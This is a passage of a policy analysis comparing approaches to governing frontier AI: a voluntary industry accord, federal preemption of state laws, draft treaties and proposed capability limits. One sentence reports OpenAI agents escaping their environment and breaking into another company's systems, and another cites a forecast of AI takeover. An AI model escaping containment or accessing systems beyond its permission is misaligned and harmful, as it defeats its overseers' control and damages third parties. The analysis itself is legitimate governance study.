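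Outside assessments differ mostly on whether self-regulation is a good idea. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and a path toward self-regulation. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get.

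#### The deadlines

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. They agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
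| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, if possible |

A company that misses one of these dates faces no stated penalty. The last date is only a goal, since the White House wrote that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). No date applies to finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any model. Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover.

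The government can still put pressure on a company that does nothing. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might qualify. But such a case would be unusual over a one-page pact, and Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. When the task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the government for contracts and export licences may take such a warning seriously even without a written penalty.

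The Accord's depth depends on what the six would have done without it. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in 2023, and several of the others have published safety frameworks and employ safety teams. For them, the December deadlines may require little more than a new contract and an announcement. The deadlines could require more of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and of xAI, which has a record of fulfilling promises late. An auditor with real access could also find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down, but the Accord does not guarantee that access.

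Compared with the 2023 pledges, the Accord adds a board committee and a continuing auditor, and the companies agreed to dates within ten weeks of signing. In other respects it repeats them. It is voluntary, it covers only companies that chose to join, and officials again describe it as proof that the industry is taking responsibility. Allan's complaint that the Paris climate agreement repackaged earlier rules would apply fairly well to the Accord. The first good test will come in January, when anyone can check whether six companies have named an auditor.

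### Overriding state laws

A weak international agreement leaves each government free to adopt stricter rules at home, but a weak national law can stop states from doing so. This makes a weak national law the most direct form of entrenchment in this record. A few lines of the law's text determine whether states keep that freedom. If Congress sets a minimum standard for companies, California or Illinois can still demand more. If it sets a maximum, any stricter state rule on the same subject becomes void.

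State laws matter beyond their own borders because a developer usually builds one version of a model for the whole country. If one large state requires an audit, the results are useful everywhere. If each of the 50 states independently had a 2 percent chance per year of passing a stronger law than any yet in force, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 64 percent. That figure is generous, since states copy one another and most are too small to set terms for the industry. If a federal ceiling barred stronger state laws, only Congress could act, and it has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models since the pledges began in 2023. People who want a stronger law are clearly better off when several legislatures could pass one than when only Congress can.

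Opponents of state AI rules have tried several times to limit what states can require. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's 2026 proposal for a national policy would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it. A federal law that cancelled existing state duties and put little in their place would be worse for safety than no federal law.

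#### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and the dispute that followed was mainly about whether it was rigorous enough to justify overriding them.

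According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control.

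Those numbers, $1 billion and 50 people, come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company must assess and describe in its framework. Anthropic's draft would use nearly the same wording to decide when the government may stop a release, and would also require the danger to be imminent. A high threshold does little harm when it only determines what a company has to write about, but it is much more restrictive as a condition for intervening, because officials may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before a model has done anything. Copying text from a weak law into a stronger one saves time, but the text may not suit its new purpose.

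Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and says the draft would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim thought Congress was unusually open to acting on AI and that passing this bill could end the opportunity. This entrenchment argument is plausible because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. It is stronger here than for the Accord because the weak bill could displace a more demanding one that already existed.

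Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's policy proposals would look like as a bill. The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this reply, arguing that anyone who circulates a bill shows lawmakers what they would settle for. If the developer best known for asking for regulation offers weak terms, lawmakers have little reason to demand stronger ones from the rest of the industry.

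A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology firms over the proposal. Whether a federal law would allow such a rule depends on how broadly Congress writes its override of state laws.

After the criticism, Anthropic said that the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A narrow override of state laws might cancel only duplicate paperwork, such as separate incident reports to several states, while a broad one could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place in 2028.

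## The argument over first steps in AI, and how far the history applies

Congress can override a state law, but no legislature can make rules for both American and Chinese AI developers. Shared rules would take an international agreement, and people who want one disagree about what governments should sign first. Some would start with a broad treaty and add limits in protocols, as governments did for the ozone layer. Others expect progress from many overlapping bodies and non-binding norms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty that would ban the most dangerous development outright.

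### A convention with a strict first protocol

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a framework convention that would commit governments to share AI's benefits, reduce its risks and make joint decisions about its future. Unlike the 1992 climate convention, it would be followed almost immediately by a demanding safety protocol, which would sort AI systems by the global risk they pose.

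| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international rule |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until safety methods improve |

Most systems would need at most a licence if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, even the joint laboratory would hold back. The protocol would therefore become stricter as the danger grew, without a new treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits by vote.

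This depends on determining which tier a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say the methods for doing so are at an early stage, and suggest using the most cautious reasonable estimate. A government that disliked a restriction could dispute the estimate every time. Governments could also adopt the convention, which is the easier half of the proposal, without the protocols. The paper suggests leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that governments can sign the convention sooner. If the protocols then stalled, governments would be left with a statement of aims and an annual conference.

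In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) also favour a convention with specific obligations from the start, but on issues where governments already agree. Such a convention is easier to negotiate, but those issues may not be the most dangerous.

### Many bodies and no treaty

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick, predicts that no single institution will govern AI. Separate bodies, each with whichever members suited its task, could assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits and deal with security threats. Klein and Patrick think treaties will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so governments would begin with non-binding principles, which international organisations could gradually build into their work. Brookings' *Network architecture for global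 AI policy* also recommends expanding the existing network of bodies rather than consolidating it.

Klein and Patrick admit that such a system can leave gaps, and that dissatisfied countries can set up rival bodies. They describe cyberspace governance as a cautionary tale.

The alternative has its own risks. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent among 125 parties. They also argue that an ineffective central AI body could become entrenched and act as "a blockade against better efforts". If it failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals later.

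*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* doesn't conclude that scattered bodies are safe. Many separate trade agreements did merge into the World Trade Organization, but only after decades. The paper recommends watching whether AI bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps in the rules without being told to. One of the gaps it listed in 2020 was AI that can do every task better than people. Nearly seven years later, governments still have no agreement limiting such AI, so the scattered approach is doing badly by that test.

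The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is sceptical for a different reason. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a later book by Maas and calls its account of the regime complex a "glass-half full analysis". The book uses the word "we" more than 400 times, but in Chesterman's view it never explains why the people with power over AI would build what "we" need. Private companies make many of the most important decisions. In a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, governments made commitments of their own but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

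Chesterman accepts that shallow agreements with many members helped human rights norms develop over the twentieth century. The objection is that AI may not allow that much time. This is a strong argument against relying on norms alone, but it also applies to slow treaty talks. The Council of Europe's AI convention took roughly two years to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026), even though its duties are light.

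### A ban from the start

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that many to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the equipment.

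Few treaties have required as much of governments as the limit on AI training that Scher and colleagues propose. They argue that governments can't safely wait and impose the limit later, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Better methods also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. After three years it would be a twenty-seventh, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² to have the same effect. Delay therefore makes the treaty harder to enforce, even if governments remain just as willing to sign it.

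This is a good argument against delay but not against weak agreements, because refusing a weak agreement doesn't stop the research either.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty, and they describe a gradual route to it in an appendix. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would test ways to verify limits, and finally they would adopt the ban. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, although in the main text they write "we propose" of a staged approach.

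Even people who want a ban can see a use for weak first steps. The steps they favour differ from a summit declaration mainly because they would prepare governments to check one another's data centres.

The draft also has a serious weakness, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Even this very strong agreement would keep the veto that slows weak ones, though each country would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

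In July 2026 another American group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power might make abuse less likely, but it would increase the number of parties that have to agree.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

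On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show their safeguards were adequate before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

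Views at OpenAI have changed considerably since 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and would require "something like a global surveillance regime". By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused some of its development the month before, after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

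To agree on a shared limit, companies need a common way to measure their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give that word a one-in-five chance, for a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. Each company could promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

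Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it measures the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable with more reinforcement learning.

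The ozone treaty had a similar problem when companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which it did not yet limit. AI companies could switch methods much faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

If companies set the first limit well above today's models, the agreement would not constrain them until they reached it. Likewise, the landmine ban was no burden to Finland at first, and Finland left when it became one. But a shared limit would be better than the separate promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened, because each company would know that its rivals had made the same promise. The agreement would still need a way to check that companies were keeping that promise.

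The exchange of figures may be more valuable than the proposed limit. European governments could set sensible limits on sulphur only after years of shared measurements, and AI has no equivalent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. A weak agreement that made such reports compulsory and comparable would be useful even if companies never agreed on a limit.

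### Comparing AI with the older cases

Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat nuclear, climate and aviation agreements as partial models, but note that AI may leave less room for error and give governments stronger reasons to cheat. The table compares AI with three of the older problems.

| | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Landmines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Ozone hole, cause not yet proven | Fallout in milk | Dead and injured civilians | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
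| Cheap substitute | New chemicals | Underground tests | Most signatories had little need for one | Today's models, though not for a company that wants to lead |
| Who had to agree | Countries with a few large producers | Three nuclear powers | Any willing government | Mainly the United States and China |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, in the air | Yes above ground, with difficulty below | Partly | Large data centres yes, research hardly |
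| Military value | Low | High | Low for most signatories | High |
| Do those who decide bear the harm? | Partly | Yes | In some countries | Yes, if the danger is near |

The small number of leading developers is the most encouraging similarity with ozone. It also means that a declaration with 80 signatures may do less than an agreement between two governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A group of smaller countries could not do for AI what Canada and its partners did for landmines, because the leading companies are based elsewhere.

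The most discouraging difference is that the most capable AI models have no harmless substitute. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a model's capability is both what a company wants and the source of the danger. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which might satisfy most customers but probably not investors or military leaders.

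Military value makes agreement harder still. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and Chesterman observes that those best able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. But governments have no military use for a system that escapes everyone's control, so a limit aimed narrowly at that danger may be easier to reach than a limit on military AI in general.

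Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would find it much harder to learn what the people inside have discovered. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Rival governments would want to see each other's evidence, but would have even stronger reasons than a company to hide their own.

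Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to the UN's nuclear agency. These examples include only crises that led to institutions, and the European air pollution convention came before forests began dying in West Germany. But AI does lack a harm as visible as fallout. A moderate accident might supply one, though governments might then fix only the part that frightened people, as they did with the partial test ban. For example, they might prevent break-ins while companies continued to build more capable systems.

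#### Whether the people deciding would suffer

Gardiner's argument about climate change, which he thinks can also apply to AI, requires most of the harm to come after the people making the decisions have died. Some forecasts put AI's dangers much sooner. In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If that is right, today's leaders would be among the victims, and even a selfish generation would have a reason to act.

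They could still fail to act because of free riding. Suppose the head of an AI company believes its next model has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that if the company stops, a rival has a 90 percent chance of building an equally dangerous one. Stopping would then lower the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, and the company would lose its lead. An agreement that stopped both companies would remove the risk. Unlike people in different generations, these companies and their governments can bargain with one another and punish cheating.

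This makes AI more like nuclear war than climate change, and so a better candidate for a strong treaty. Shadow solutions are still possible, because a president who expects to leave office in two years, or who doesn't believe the forecasts, may prefer a token agreement.

### The calculation over three years

If the danger is this close, a weak agreement also has less time to affect later ones. The earlier model of delay counted harm over an unlimited future. This version counts it over three years and again assumes that a strong agreement ends the harm and arrives at a constant yearly rate, *r*. If *h* is the yearly harm until then, the expected harm is *h*(1 − e^(−3*r*))/*r*. One unit is a year of unreduced harm, and the weak agreement cuts harm by 10 percent, so *h* is 1 without it and 0.9 with it.

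| | Yearly rate | Expected harm, three years | Expected harm, unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weak agreement | 5% | 2.79 | 20 |
| Weak agreement speeds up the strong one | 8% | 2.40 | 11.25 |
| Weak agreement delays the strong one | 4% | 2.54 | 22.5 |
| Weak agreement blocks the strong one completely | 0% | 2.70 | No limit |

The weak agreement that lowers the rate to 4 percent does more good than harm for about 26 years, but more harm than good in the long run. Over three years it is clearly worth having, and so is one that blocks a strong agreement completely, because at a rate of 5 percent there is only a 14 percent chance of a strong agreement in that time anyway. Any weak agreement that cuts harm by more than about 7 percent is worth having over those three years, whatever it does to the chance of a strong one.

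It makes little difference that a takeover would be a single event rather than a steady flow of harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a year until a strong agreement arrives, the risk over three years is about 24 percent with no weak agreement. A weak agreement that cuts the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the three-year risk to about 22 percent at the 4 percent rate and 21 percent at the 8 percent rate.

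The result depends much more on whether the weak agreement reduces harm. Nobody has shown that any existing AI agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent. If an agreement doesn't reduce the risk at all, changing the rate does not have a large effect either way. Lowering the rate to 4 percent adds about two weeks of harm over the three years, and raising it to 8 percent removes about six weeks.

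The result also assumes that a strong agreement is unlikely to come soon. If the rate were 50 percent a year, a weak agreement that lowered it to 40 percent would do slightly more harm than good, with a total of 1.57 units compared with 1.55 without it. So people who think governments are close to accepting real limits have good reason to worry about entrenchment, even if they expect a catastrophe within three years.

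The three-year figures exclude any harm after the end of 2029. Even if nothing terrible has happened by then, the danger will probably remain, and governments will still have whatever agreement they signed. Harm may also grow as models improve, in which case a weak agreement written for today's systems might be least effective in the third year, when the need for it is greatest.

The assumption of a constant rate is even less realistic, because a sudden crisis could do more to bring about a treaty than years of negotiation. Suppose a crisis halfway through the three years is the only opportunity for a strong agreement, and the chance of reaching it is 50 percent if there is no weak agreement. A weak agreement that cuts harm by 10 percent then does more harm than good if it lowers that chance below 33 percent. This could happen if ministers responded to the crisis by pointing to auditors and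 hotlines they already had.

A weak agreement could also raise that chance, if governments had used it to locate chips, test inspections and draft a text. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects at most "narrow windows of opportunity" for international cooperation on AI, and argues that the United States could best use them if it already had working rules at home. It therefore mainly recommends concentrating on domestic rules for now. But domestic rules would not give American and Chinese inspectors practice in each other's data centres, which the two governments would probably need before either trusted the other to stop.
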